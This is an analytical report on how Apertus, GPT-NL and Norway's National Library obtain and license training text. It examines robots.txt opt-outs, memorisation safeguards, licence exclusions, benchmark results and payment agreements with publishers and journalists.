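Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 were exceptions, scoring 0.7 or higher. All came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which are also on many websites. Even a different line break changes the tokens and therefore which ones are skipped, so a model trained on several slightly different copies can learn every word.

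Shakespeare's works are out of copyright, but the same failure can occur with a modern text that exists in many slightly different copies, such as a news agency report that hundreds of papers reprint, each with its own layout. Deduplication removes some of these copies, so the two measures support each other.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) makes a stronger claim for version 1.5, saying that the method "disables verbatim memorization of text sequences longer than 50 tokens". But the method skips one token in 50 only on average. If each token has a 2% chance of being skipped, the chance that a passage of *n* tokens contains no skipped token is 0.98ⁿ, which is 36% for 50 tokens and 13% for 100 tokens (about 75 words). The method makes long quotations unlikely, but the model can still reproduce short ones.

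It also gives the Frisian baker little protection, because a model can learn that she had a stroke without memorising the reporter's sentence about it.

### What counts as consent

In the same summary, the Swiss National AI Institute states that it has filtered the data to respect "consent by website owners". The method honours many refusals that other developers ignore, but the word "consent" is harder to justify, because the developers treat every site that has not refused as if it had agreed. Longpre and colleagues, who documented the spread of these refusals, explicitly decline to say whether a site without restrictions has consented.

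The Frisian village newspaper shows how many routes lead into the corpus.

| The newspaper's situation | The baker's story |
|---|---|
| It blocked GPTBot in 2024, and its domain is on the team's list | Deleted from every crawl |
| It blocked GPTBot in 2024, but its domain is too small for the list | Kept |
| It has never had a robots.txt file | Kept |
| It closed in 2020, and its site is offline | Kept |
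| It forbids AI training on its terms-of-use page only | Kept |
| It blocked GPTBot, but a regional portal that blocks nobody reprinted the story | The portal's copy is kept |
| It first blocked GPTBot in June 2025 | Kept, even in version 1.5 |

The second row could apply to many sites. C4 alone has text from almost 16 million domains, and the team checked no more than two million. Those two million supply the most text, so checking the rest might remove few additional tokens. But a village newspaper is the kind of site that would go unchecked, and its opt-out would then have no effect.

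A developer who followed sites' written terms of use, as well as their machine-readable robots.txt files, would have to give up much more text. Longpre and colleagues found that 45–55% of the tokens in their three corpora came from sites whose terms restricted use of the content, compared with 5–7% restricted by robots.txt. Some of these terms forbid only commercial use or reposting, and courts disagree about whether a ban written in ordinary prose is a valid opt-out.

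Articles reprinted on other sites are harder to remove. Fan and colleagues searched their corpus for runs of 50 words that also appear in *New York Times* articles. Before the filter, 0.354% of documents contained such a run, and afterwards 0.267% still did, mainly because other sites, including personal blogs, had republished the articles. The researchers regard robots.txt as the most practical signal available, since it is very hard to tell who owns each document and what they want.

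A publisher could also ask Common Crawl to delete its old pages, but even prompt and complete deletion wouldn't remove them from FineWeb2 or from the copies of old releases that developers already have. The Apertus method relies only on robots.txt files, so the publisher would also have to block a crawler on the list for Apertus to exclude its pages. Filtering by each developer is more reliable than deletion at the source in that respect, because it works whether or not the archive still holds the page, but it depends on each developer choosing to do it.

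Version 1.5, in the last row of the table, has 17 trillion text tokens, including data collected up to 28 April 2026, but the Swiss National AI Institute reused the list of robots.txt files from January 2025. The retroactive filter therefore misses sites that opted out in the fifteen months between those dates, and their older pages stay in. Pages they published after opting out are kept out only if the site blocks CCBot, because Common Crawl still collects pages from sites that block only GPTBot. Judging by the January 2025 counts, many sites block GPTBot but not CCBot.

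The team could have fixed this by downloading two million small text files again, a trivial job compared with training a 70-billion-parameter model. The summary gives no reason for keeping the old list. Perhaps the developers wanted to reuse text they had already filtered for the first version, including FineWeb2. The method's main attraction was that it applied recent opt-outs to text collected earlier, but with the old list it misses any opt-outs made since that list was compiled.

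Images get weaker protection than text. According to the summary, the team removed opted-out sites from two image collections, MINT-1T and PixMo-Cap, but only if the sites were already on a list it had compiled from text sources. An illustrator's portfolio or a photo archive with few words would seldom be among the top million domains for text, so the team would usually have kept its images without checking its robots.txt file. The summary doesn't make clear whether the team applied the filter to the other image collections, one of which has about a billion images.

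### Licences and open questions

The developers also say that they used only permissively licensed collections. The web corpus FineWeb2 has an open licence, but the people who compiled it and issued the licence don't own the pages in it, so training on those pages still depends on an exception such as the EU's rule on text and data mining.

The exclusion of share-alike licences is also incomplete. The Swiss National AI Institute describes a strict policy against them for version 1.5, but its list of sources includes People's Speech, a collection of recordings under both CC-BY and the share-alike licence CC-BY-SA. The institute may have used only the CC-BY part, but it doesn't say so, as it does for two other mixed collections. The first version of Apertus also used a Wikipedia corpus of 33 billion tokens in its last training stage, and FineWeb2, which both versions use, contains Wikipedia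 pages in many languages.

Outsiders can discover such things because the team released, for the first version, the code that rebuilds the corpus, the toxicity classifiers, the planted passages and copies of the model from different points in training. Someone with enough storage could rebuild the corpus and check whether it includes a particular newspaper's articles. That is close to full disclosure, and more than BigScience could offer for the parts of ROOTS that it had no right to publish. Hernández-Cano and colleagues presented the work at a major computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

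Version 1.5 had less complete documentation when it was released that month. The summary links to the list of datasets but describes the code for preparing the new text as "soon to come". Until that code is public, outsiders can read about how the team prepared the text but can't repeat the process.

In the summary, the Swiss National AI Institute ticked "yes" when asked whether it used crawlers or had someone use them on its behalf, but it didn't name any crawlers or websites or give any dates. The "yes" may refer to Common Crawl's crawler, which collected most of the text, or to the program that fetched the robots.txt files. It may also mean that the institute collected new pages itself. A publisher who wanted to block that crawler would need to know its name.

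## The Netherlands: GPT-NL trains only on text it has permission to use

GPT-NL's developers train the Dutch and English model only on text they have permission to use, whereas the Apertus team kept a website's text unless the owner had blocked an AI crawler. TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, leads the project with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI). They began in 2023 and have €13.5 million from the Dutch government.

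While they were still collecting text, a copyright group forced another Dutch model offline.

### GEITje and the demand from BREIN

Edwin Rijgersberg, a machine learning engineer, built GEITje as a hobby by continuing the training of Mistral 7B, an open model from a French company, on 10 billion tokens of Dutch. The model's Hugging Face page, *GEITje-7B*, names his two sources as Google's web corpus MADLAD-400 and the Dutch Gigacorpus, a large collection of books and other texts.

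BREIN, a Dutch foundation that enforces copyright, forced the Gigacorpus offline in the summer of 2024 with a cease-and-desist demand, as Digital Watch's *Dutch copyright group shuts down AI training dataset* reports. In January 2025 it objected that the GEITje model had been trained on articles copied from news sites and on tens of thousands of Dutch books from Library Genesis, a pirate library that Dutch courts had found unlawful. Rijgersberg replied that the law allows text and data mining for science and that scientists used his model. BREIN answered that anyone could download the model for commercial use, and that researchers must have lawful access to the text they mine. It cited the AI Act for the lawful-access requirement, though this comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

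No court ruled on the dispute. Copyright experts had told Rijgersberg that the matter was less clear-cut than some rightsholders claimed, but he gave in anyway. "I cannot afford to engage in a lengthy and costly legal battle," he wrote in a statement quoted in TorrentFreak's *LLM Taken Down Following Legal Pressure from Anti-Piracy Group* (2025).

Naming his sources may have made him easier for BREIN to pursue, but about a week later BREIN also took down a second Dutch model, whose maker had named none. This maker had mentioned billions of tokens of literature, news and textbooks, and BREIN thought it very unlikely that so much text was all free of copyright. It asked where the text came from and whether the maker had a licence, and threatened to sue. The maker withdrew the model without further discussion.

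So being vague didn't protect the second developer. But these are only two cases, and BREIN publicises its successes, so outsiders can't tell how many undocumented models it has missed. Naming the Gigacorpus must have made the claim against GEITje easier. Rijgersberg's lack of money probably mattered at least as much, because a company with lawyers could have tested the scientific exception in court.

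### What counts as permission

For GPT-NL, van Oort and colleagues start from the principle that copyright holders should have agreed to the use of their text, either in writing or through a permissive licence. They also accept works whose copyright has expired. If the law is unclear, they assume the owner did not intend the text for training.

The result is a public corpus that anyone can download. It has 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of computer code and 48 billion of mostly German and Danish. Grouping its Dutch collections by kind gives this picture:

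| Dutch text | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Councils, ministries, parliament and courts | 23.2 | 64% |
| YouTube transcripts translated by machine | 6.2 | 17% |
| Old books, newspapers and archives | 4.1 | 11% |
| EU documents and Belgian company bylaws | 1.4 | 4% |
| Sentences made from Wikidata | 1.3 | 4% |
| Research, school material and other | 0.2 | under 1% |
| Web pages with a checked licence | 0.04 | 0.1% |

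Municipal councils and similar local bodies supply 14.1 billion tokens, more than a third of the total. Training on this corpus would expose a model to a lot of text about planning permits but very little about subjects such as films or football. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus contains little recent information about the world compared with web corpora such as FineWeb2.

The historical texts are at least a century old, and software had to read them from scans, which introduced errors. *System Architecture Document* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), a technical account of how TNO trained the model, reports an error rate of about 8% in the digitised records of the Nationaal Archief, some of which come from the Dutch East India Company. The archives also contain a lot of harmful content. The team kept them for what they record about Dutch history, but planned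 to repeat riskier collections less often in training.

The filtering involves more manual checking than in most large corpora. Staff run a sample of each collection through the filters, read the texts that score near the cut-offs, and adjust the cut-offs for that collection. They do this partly because a language identifier tends to score dialects as less Dutch and would remove too many of them. A program replaces personal data automatically. A check of 100 documents found no personal data that the program had missed, but if 3% of all documents still contained some, a sample of that size would show none about one time in twenty.

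Much of the rest of the corpus comes from Common Corpus, a collection of about 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed and out-of-copyright text assembled by the company PleIAs. It had plenty of English and code but only about 8 billion tokens of Dutch, mostly from national library texts about 140 years old. About three-quarters of GPT-NL's English is also old, out-of-copyright text. The German Commons, released in 2025, has about 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German. That is over four times GPT-NL's public Dutch text, but German also has about four times as many native speakers as Dutch. The German collection allows text under share-alike licences, which GPT-NL does not.

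### Looking for licences on the open web

Some websites state that anyone may reuse their text. To find them, the GPT-NL team worked with the Dutch Language Institute and KU Leuven, a Belgian university, on a tool and corpus called C5, the Common Crawl Creative Commons Corpus.

Earlier tools searched each page's code for a web address belonging to Creative Commons, the organisation behind licences such as CC-BY. This catches many pages that only mention a licence. C5 breaks the page into its parts, as a browser does, and records where each licence appears. It ranks a licence declared in the page's metadata above a link in the text. It also records whether a page's licences contradict each other.

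The first release covers seven Common Crawl releases and eight languages. It has 149 billion tokens, of which 2.8 billion are Dutch and 197 million West Frisian.

Location alone can still mislead. A footer may contain a CC-BY notice that applies only to the icons on the site. The GPT-NL team wanted no such mistakes at all, so it filtered the Dutch part further:

1. Keep only websites whose licences are permissive or that mark their text as public domain.
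2. Keep only pages where the licence is in the header or footer, since a notice there usually covers the whole site.
3. Rank the remaining sites by size, check by hand every site with more than 250,000 words, and drop all the others.

Only 37 million words remained, between 1 and 2% of the Dutch in C5. Some of the loss is harmless, because C5 repeats a page each time Common Crawl collected it. But the last step drops every small site, whatever its licence. If the Frisian village newspaper put CC-BY in its footer, it would still need more than 600 stories of 400 words before anyone checked it. The Apertus team didn't check small sites either, but it kept their text.

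### Why Wikipedia is missing

Wikipedia states its licence clearly on every page, but Van Oort and colleagues exclude it because the licence is share-alike. They reason that a model may count as an adaptation of its training text, since the text shapes the weights and the model can sometimes reproduce passages. If it does, TNO would have to let anyone pass GPT-NL on for free. The team also excludes text whose licence forbids adaptations, since the model may be one, and text with a non-commercial licence, because it wants the model to be usable commercially.

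Paul Keller finds the exclusion hard to understand. In Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), he calls Dutch Wikipedia easily the most comprehensive body of high-quality Dutch text under an open licence. He argues that share-alike terms almost certainly don't apply to a model's weights, and cites a 2024 legal analysis by Martin Senftleben and Kacper Szkalej.

No court appears to have settled the question, so both sides are estimating a legal risk. There is some tension in the project's position, because the team accepts CC-BY text, and if a model is an adaptation, CC-BY's duty to credit authors should apply to it too. That duty is much easier to meet than giving the model away, since publishing a list of sources is a plausible way to give credit.

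TNO also has more to lose than a fully open project would. Apertus is free to download anyway, so a share-alike duty would change little. GPT-NL's developers plan to charge for licences and pay newspapers from the income. If Wikipedia's terms did apply to the weights, a single customer could republish the model and most of that income would disappear. Even a small chance that Keller is wrong might therefore justify TNO leaving Wikipedia out, though it means the model learns from fewer good Dutch texts.

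### Text that other models rewrote

The team used freely reusable facts from Wikidata to replace some of what Wikipedia would have supplied. Each fact consists of a subject, a property and a value, such as Willem-Alexander, noble title, Prince of Orange. A script turned each fact into a Dutch sentence. The sentences were repetitive, so the team had Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, paraphrase them. Van Oort and colleagues admit that the result still reads worse than human writing.

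The GPT-NL team allows text rewritten by a model only if the facts come from a traceable source and the model is unlikely to add material of its own. Asking a model to write a new encyclopedia article would break this rule. Phi-4 is a hard case even when the team has permission to use the source text, because the model was not built under GPT-NL's permission rule. Microsoft's licence lets the team use Phi-4, but the people whose writing taught it to paraphrase may not have agreed to that use of their work.

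The YouTube transcripts raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The team took English and Spanish transcripts of videos that uploaders had licensed under CC-BY, and translated them into Dutch with Google's MADLAD-400 translation model. Google developed this model alongside the MADLAD-400 web corpus, one of the two sources of training text for GEITje. An uploader's licence is also weaker evidence of consent than a signed contract, since other people may speak in the video and few uploaders can have expected their videos to be used to train a Dutch language model.

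De Oliveira Filho and colleagues also class the transcripts as low quality, because the automatic transcription is often inaccurate and the translation adds its own errors. In one sample they print, the speaker in a video about cryptocurrencies welcomes viewers back to "een andere video", a word-for-word translation of "another video". A Dutch speaker would say "een nieuwe video", because "andere" here means "different". With 6.2 billion tokens of such text, the model has many chances to learn unnatural phrasing like this.

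### The newspapers' archives

Most of GPT-NL's modern, well-edited Dutch comes from an agreement that TNO announced in July 2025 with the news agency ANP and members of NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of commercial news publishers. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), the agreement covers archives from more than 30 national and regional titles, totaling over 20 billion tokens. Other private contributors bring the total to about 25 billion tokens. Together with the public corpus, GPT-NL has about 61 billion tokens of Dutch.

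TNO calls this the world's first collective agreement of its kind. Its announcement refers to publishers who represent the vast majority of the market, while its 2026 progress report, *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL*, refers to all publishers.

The publishers receive nothing up front. Contributors share half of the net licence revenue once the model earns any. Norway's state, by contrast, pays its newspapers a fixed amount. If GPT-NL made €1 million a year in net licence revenue, contributors would share €500,000. Even if all of that went to 30 news titles, each would get less than €17,000 a year on average.

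A payment to a publisher also may not reach the person who wrote the article. Keller notes that the Dutch authors' union says it is unclear whether and how journalists will be paid. If the Frisian village newspaper had joined the agreement, its publisher might eventually receive some money, but the reporter might get nothing. Nobody would have to ask the baker for permission either.

GPT-NL's staff say they want publishers to be able to leave, but withdrawing a text doesn't remove its influence on the existing model. The team first planned to let contributors join and withdraw whenever they liked, then realised that it couldn't retrain the model for every request. A contributor who leaves can now either have TNO take measures to stop the model from reproducing the text, or keep being paid until a new version replaces the one trained on it.

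Contributors may also join a Content Board, which has a say in the model's future. The national library has been a member since 2024. The library supplied only out-of-copyright texts, so it holds its seat as the keeper of a collection rather than as a rights holder.

The project publishes descriptions of the private text but not the text, so outsiders can read and search about 60% of the Dutch that went into GPT-NL and must rely on the developers' descriptions for the rest. The agreement also provides for measures to prevent anyone from extracting articles from the model. TNO hasn't described these measures in its announcements, and people outside the pilot projects can't yet test them, although they can test the Goldfish loss in Apertus.

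### Repeating scarce text

Extraction of training text is a concern because the developers trained GPT-NL on much of its Dutch text several times. Between June and December 2025, they trained the 26-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion tokens, drawn from a collection of 549 billion. They repeated the Dutch text more often than the rest to keep English and code from crowding it out.

De Oliveira Filho and colleagues give enough figures to estimate how often the model trained on each text. In the first of the three main rounds, the team repeated 21 billion tokens of Dutch to supply 140 billion, so the model trained on each text between six and seven times. The newspapers arrived in time for the second round. The second and third rounds each used the Dutch text about twice, and a short final stage drew more heavily on the best sources. If the sampling was even, the model trained on a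 typical newspaper article about five times and a council document from the first batch about twelve times.

Repetition lets a developer get more from scarce text, and FineWeb2 also repeats its best pages. But repetition can't add subjects that the text doesn't cover, and it makes a model more likely to copy its training text verbatim.

### How GPT-NL scored

Rijgersberg, the maker of GEITje, had led the NFI's part of GPT-NL until September 2025. In June 2026 he critically examined the model's results, comparing the test scores in the technical account by de Oliveira Filho and colleagues with those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2. According to Keller, at least two of these models beat GPT-NL on each of four Dutch tests, although none was designed specifically for Dutch. Keller then added the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus to the comparison.

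| Task | GPT-NL, Dutch | GPT-NL, similar English test | Apertus 8B, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 2 | 10 | 41.5 |
| Spotting ungrammatical sentences | 19 | 17 | higher than GPT-NL |
| Finding answers in a text | 51 | 66 | higher than GPT-NL |
| Summarising | 61 | 67 | higher than GPT-NL |

The rows use different scales. In the first two, 0 is what a model would get by guessing and 100 is perfect. If a model's errors fall evenly across the four possible answers, a score of 2 on the knowledge test means it answered about 27% of the questions correctly, against 25% for guessing. Apertus's 41.5 corresponds to about 56%. In the last row, even a bad summary scores about 61, so GPT-NL's result is at the bottom of the usable range, though De Oliveira Filho and colleagues called it acceptable.

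Keller concludes that GPT-NL lags because its developers refused most of the data the law allows. He concedes that the comparison with Apertus 8B was not a controlled experiment, and the two models differ greatly. Apertus 8B has fewer than a third of GPT-NL's parameters, but it trained on 15 trillion tokens, over seven times as many. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so Apertus 8B used more than twice as much, which may explain some of its lead.

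The permission rule probably still caused part of the gap, since it limited how much text GPT-NL had and what that text was about. The web corpus HPLT 3.0 alone has over 150 billion tokens of Dutch. But a shortage of Dutch can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-NL also did badly on the English knowledge test, which covers life in the UK, despite having 207 billion tokens of English. The age of that text seems a more likely reason than its language. To separate these causes, someone would have to train two small models of the same size, one on GPT-NL's corpus and one on the same number of tokens from the web. Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison to test Apertus's opt-out rule, but they removed far less text.

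The scores are also provisional, because the developers had not yet fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues partly blame the test format, which requires the model to answer with a single letter. Apertus 8B was at the same stage of training, so the lack of fine-tuning and the test format only partly explain the scores. Rijgersberg expects fine-tuning to bring small gains at most.

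### The project's answer

TNO doesn't seem to have replied to Rijgersberg directly, but its staff had already explained why they weren't aiming for the highest scores. Van Oort and colleagues argue that language models are most useful for working with information a user supplies, rather than as stores of knowledge. A civil servant might give GPT-NL a set of regulations and ask for a plain summary. In TNO's *Time setter story* (2026), van Oort says the team doesn't want a model that "just regurgitates the whole of the internet". On this view, a very low score for general knowledge doesn't matter much.

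The project used to be more ambitious. While training was under way in 2025, its founder, Selmar Smit, told IO+, a Dutch technology news site, that he expected the approach to lead eventually to "the same level of performance". In February 2026 the product manager, Saskia Lensink, said that GPT-NL summarised better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", a low standard by then. By April she was arguing for a model that is "good enough", as IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026) reports.

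It is fairer to judge GPT-NL on the work its developers chose for it, and their own results on that work are mixed. They fine-tuned an unfinished version of GPT-NL and the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on the same instructions. OLMo 2 was pretrained on about six times as much text but did only slightly better at tasks such as summarising and simplifying. However, another language model marked the answers, and the test questions came from the same sources as the fine-tuning examples. On independent tests, the fine-tuned versions of GPT-NL did poorly across many tasks.

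The developers also tested how well GPT-NL could find and use information in long documents, which is close to its intended use. With documents of about 4,000 tokens, it averaged 80%, compared with 95% for Meta's Llama 3.1. At about 16,000 tokens, the scores were 70% and 92%. This was again an unfinished version, and the gap may have more to do with how the team trained the model on long texts than with using only permitted text. But it weakens the argument that GPT-NL scores low only on tasks it was never meant to do.

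### A levy instead of permission

If GPT-NL sells badly, publishers will earn very little from their half of the revenue. Keller therefore proposes a levy on the revenue from all commercial AI models trained on publicly available information. Rightsholders could no longer opt out of training under the EU's text and data mining exception, but they would have a right to payment that they couldn't sign away. They could still negotiate licences for uses after training, such as letting a chatbot look up today's news.

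Keller points out that GPT-NL already shares its income in much this way. A common fund, which grows as the model earns money, pays contributors according to how their text is used. But a contract binds only developers who choose to sign it, and the companies with the most revenue have little reason to sign. Contracts also favour publishers big enough to negotiate. A levy could also pay individual writers, libraries and open projects such as Wikipedia, whose text developers use without paying anyone.

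Open Future has campaigned for such a levy before, so Keller is not a neutral judge of GPT-NL. Rightsholders have so far opposed the idea, understandably, since it would take away their right to refuse. The exchange may suit a newspaper that mainly wants to be paid, but a novelist who doesn't want a machine to learn from her books at any price would have no way to prevent it. The levy would also need a new European law, whereas TNO and the publishers could sign their contract straight away.

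### Still in testing

GPT-NL has been in testing since February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) describes the first five pilots, which include a chatbot for municipalities, a tool that helps officials write clearer letters and a system for sorting forensic evidence. All five had close ties to the project. The interior ministry paid for three, and TNO and the NFI ran the other two.

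The team hoped to have ten customers by the spring. The national library (KB) joined in June and listed only the ministry, TNO and the NFI as other partners. It expected a public version at the end of the year. In late November, TNO's project page, *GPT-NL*, still did not announce a release, and no scores newer than those of December 2025 seem to be public.

When the model comes out, users will need a licence to get the weights. This lets TNO keep track of who has a copy and tell them if a contributor withdraws, which the makers of a freely downloadable model can't do. The licence requirement also makes independent testing harder. In November, DPG Media, one of the publishers that supplied their archives, began trying out GPT-NL in its newsroom.

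## Norway: the state pays newspapers for training text

The Norwegian state pays the country's newspapers 45 million kroner a year, about €4 million, and in return the National Library of Norway may train language models on their articles. The newspapers that joined GPT-NL have a less certain deal, because they will earn money only if the model brings in money.

The government wanted to know what training text was worth before it agreed to pay for it. Organisations representing Norwegian rightsholders had demanded compensation in November 2023, according to *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024), Nasjonalbiblioteket's report on the experiment that followed. The library had six months to run the experiment with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

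Few institutions could have done this. Norwegian publishers deposit copies of their publications with the library, which has digitised nearly every Norwegian-language book and about 85% of all newspapers published in Norway, according to *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). The rightsholders' organisations agreed to the study, and the researchers promised not to release any model trained on the protected text.

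### The Mímir experiment

The team built two corpora. The smaller one has 40 billion words from web pages, code, Wikipedia, public documents, and books and newspapers that the library could already use freely. The larger one has 82 billion words, including 18 billion from protected books and 9 billion from protected newspapers.

The researchers trained two models from scratch, one on each corpus. They made another two by further training Mistral 7B, the French-built model that GEITje was also based on. Each model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 256 billion tokens, which meant about three passes through the smaller corpus or two through the larger.

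To compare kinds of text, the team then made nine copies of the model trained from scratch on the smaller corpus and trained each for another 40 billion tokens on a different selection of protected text. The team also fine-tuned versions of the first four models on nearly 5,000 instructions, bringing the total to 17 models.

The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills such as translation, summarising and command of Norwegian. Each skill has a score from 0 to 100, and the total is the sum of the nine scores.

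| Model | Total score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, smaller corpus | 414.0 | |
| From scratch, larger corpus | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| *Smaller corpus, then more training on:* | | |
| nonfiction and newspapers | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| newspapers | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| all books and newspapers | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| all books | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| translated books | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| fiction | 408.2 | −1.4% |
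| From Mistral, smaller corpus | 480.3 | |
| From Mistral, larger corpus | 483.0 | +0.6% |

Newspapers improved the model about twice as much as books did, and fiction made it slightly worse. De la Rosa and colleagues write that only fiction had a negative effect, but their detailed scores show a small loss for translated books too. Many translated books may be novels, which would explain the loss.

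The newspapers' gain of 26 points came from a few skills. The score for command of Norwegian, which includes tests of commas, grammar and idioms, rose from 38 to 58. Translation rose by 11 points and judging whether a review is positive by 7. World knowledge rose by less than half a point, while scores for summarising, reading comprehension, common sense, and fairness and truthfulness all fell. So the model mostly learned to write correct Norwegian from the newspapers. That is useful in a Norwegian model, but people often hope newspapers will also add knowledge of Norwegian society, and these results show little sign of that.

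The model trained on fiction wrote the most varied text but did worse than the other eight versions on grammar and punctuation. The researchers called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate, who is known for writing long passages with almost no full stops.

### What the design can and cannot show

The comparison between the two corpora does not isolate the effect of protected text. The team kept the proportions of languages and code roughly constant, so when it added Norwegian books and newspapers, it also added other text, including Swedish, Danish, English and code. This other text came to about 15 billion words, over a third of the extra material. Some of the 6.7% difference may therefore come from the corpus being more varied rather than from the protected text.

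The nine versions avoid this problem, but they trained for longer than the model they are compared with. The team made no tenth version that trained for the same extra time on unprotected text, so it is unclear how much of the newspapers' 6.4% comes from the newspaper text rather than the extra training. Comparisons among the nine are more reliable but still not quite even, because the model went through fiction, a smaller collection, more than five times and the newspapers only about twice.

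The tests also suit newspapers better than novels, and the report acknowledges that the project had no proper way to assess creative writing. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,300 words of Norwegian, so they could not learn how an argument or plot develops over a whole book. The experiment is poor evidence that fiction is useless for training a language model, and a government that set novelists' pay by these scores would treat them unfairly.

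The last pair in the table matters most for Norway's later models. When the team started from Mistral, protected text added only 0.6%, and the researchers didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance. The Mistral-based model trained without protected books or newspapers beyond those in the smaller corpus scored 38 points higher than the model trained from scratch on everything.

De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral had already learned from so much text that more of it made little difference, or that its developers had already trained it on text like the Norwegian books and newspapers. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right, because it hasn't disclosed the training corpus. The researchers regretted not using a model with documented training text, such as OLMo.

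Older agreements let the library share certain newspapers for language technology, so the team had planned to publish the smaller corpus and the models trained on it. After seeing the results, some rightsholders demanded a new interpretation of those agreements. The team left out about a billion words of newspaper text, retrained the models, and released the new versions, which performed about as well as the originals.

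### The agreement with Kopinor

Kopinor is the organisation that collects payment for the copying of Norwegian books and newspapers. On 19 December 2025 it signed a contract with the library on behalf of 23 associations of publishers, writers and artists. These are the main terms of Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material*:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Text covered | Newspapers, but not magazines, the weekly press or specialist publications; no pictures or sound |
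| Payment | 45 million kroner for 2026, then adjusted for inflation |
| Duration | Neither side can end it by ordinary notice before 1 January 2028 |
| Withdrawal | Rightsholders may withdraw works at any time, with effect for future training only |
| Removal | Rightsholders may list articles for removal; the library must act on the list every three months |
| Sharing | The library may publish models but has no right to give third parties the corpus |

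The removal list is more than most projects offer. Rightsholders can add an article because it is defamatory, breaches copyright or exposes personal data, and the library must record what it deletes. If the baker's story had appeared in a Norwegian local paper, she couldn't add it to the list herself, but she could ask the paper to. She could also write to the library, because the contract makes it responsible for the personal data it handles. Either way, models the library had already trained and released would stay in use.

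Newspapers can withdraw, but the library required that the remaining text still represent different periods, genres and forms of the language. If so many left that it no longer did, the library could end the agreement or ask for a lower price.

The parties describe the age limit on articles differently. The English contract covers press publications "published in Norway up to one year from the date of publication". Taken literally, this would license only articles less than a year old. The Norwegian version, Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller*, is no clearer. On its website, however, Kopinor describes the agreement as covering content more than a year old. The National Library of Norway counts the year back from the date it publishes a model.

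The limit must be a one-year delay, because the literal reading conflicts with the rest of the English contract. The contract is about the library's existing collections, and a corpus containing only the latest year of news could hardly represent different periods. The delay protects the newspapers' most valuable articles. The contract doesn't specify whether the year ends when training starts or when the model is released. This hasn't mattered yet, because the models the library released in August 2026 used text only up to the end of 2024.

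### Writers whom Kopinor does not represent

A newspaper archive contains text by thousands of people who never joined a union, including freelancers, guest columnists and readers who wrote letters. Norwegian law can cover their work through extended collective licensing. An organisation that represents many of the rightsholders in a field, such as Kopinor, negotiates an agreement, and the law then applies its terms to non-members too, including people who have never heard of the organisation.

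This is close to an opt-out arrangement with payment. Nobody could track down every columnist, so the arrangement is practical, but it treats silence as agreement, as the Apertus team did with websites. In a bill published on Regjeringen, the Norwegian government's website, the Ministry of Culture proposed allowing such licences only where asking each rightsholder would be burdensome or impractical, and giving every rightsholder a general right to forbid the use.

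Under the contract, the extension applies only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as representative for this kind of use. An applicant for approval must document that it represents the rightsholders and is fit to manage their rights, according to Altinn, the state's portal for official forms.

It is unclear whether Kopinor has this approval. On its website, Kopinor says that an older agreement, which lets Norwegians read digitised books online, rests on extended licensing, but it doesn't say this about the newspaper agreement. The omission is weak evidence that approval is missing, because a short description could easily leave it out. Without approval, the library may use only text whose rightsholders Kopinor represents. The parties evidently saw the risk, since they agreed to split the cost of claims from other rightsholders equally if the extension did not cover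 the training.

Denmark went further on 8 December 2025, when its culture ministry first approved an extended licence for text mining and AI, as Foged reports in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* (2026).

Such licences may also cover too much. Still (2026), in *Licensing works for AI*, asks whether Nordic collecting societies comply with EU law when they license uses that a copyright exception already permits. If the text and data mining exception covers training, a developer may be paying for permission it doesn't need. But newspapers can opt out of that exception, and a developer who relied on it would still need access to paywalled articles. A licence also spares the Norwegian library years of argument about a law that European courts haven't finished interpreting.

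### Who gets the 45 million kroner

Newspapers keep half of the state's payment and divide the other half among journalists who produce text, whether or not they belong to the union (Greger 2026, *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*). Some money goes to freelancers and to the news agency NTB first. Photographers get nothing, because the library trains only on text.

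Aftenposten, one of Norway's largest papers, gets about 450,000 kroner. A typical journalist would get 2,000 to 4,000 kroner, and some at small local papers almost 10,000, because fewer people share the money there.

The payments don't depend on how much each person wrote. A reporter who joined in 2025 could get the same as a colleague with thirty years of articles in the archive, even though the corpus contains nothing published after 2024. The head of the journalists' union, Dag Idar Tryggestad, defends this, saying individual payments would need staff to administer and would cost millions of kroner.

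The price is hard to judge. Pernille Børset, a lawyer at the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association, told Greger that the right level had been difficult to find because nobody had done this before. The library's 2026 corpus has 3.5 billion words of licensed newspaper text, so the annual fee comes to about 5 kroner for a 400-word article. That is very little, but the newspapers keep all their other rights and can sell the same archive to someone else.

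Books were supposed to follow newspapers. In *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), Kopinor and two allied organisations write that a book agreement is ready but that the government's 2027 budget has no money for it, while the newspapers' second year is funded. They argue that books offer long, connected texts and specialist knowledge that newspapers lack.

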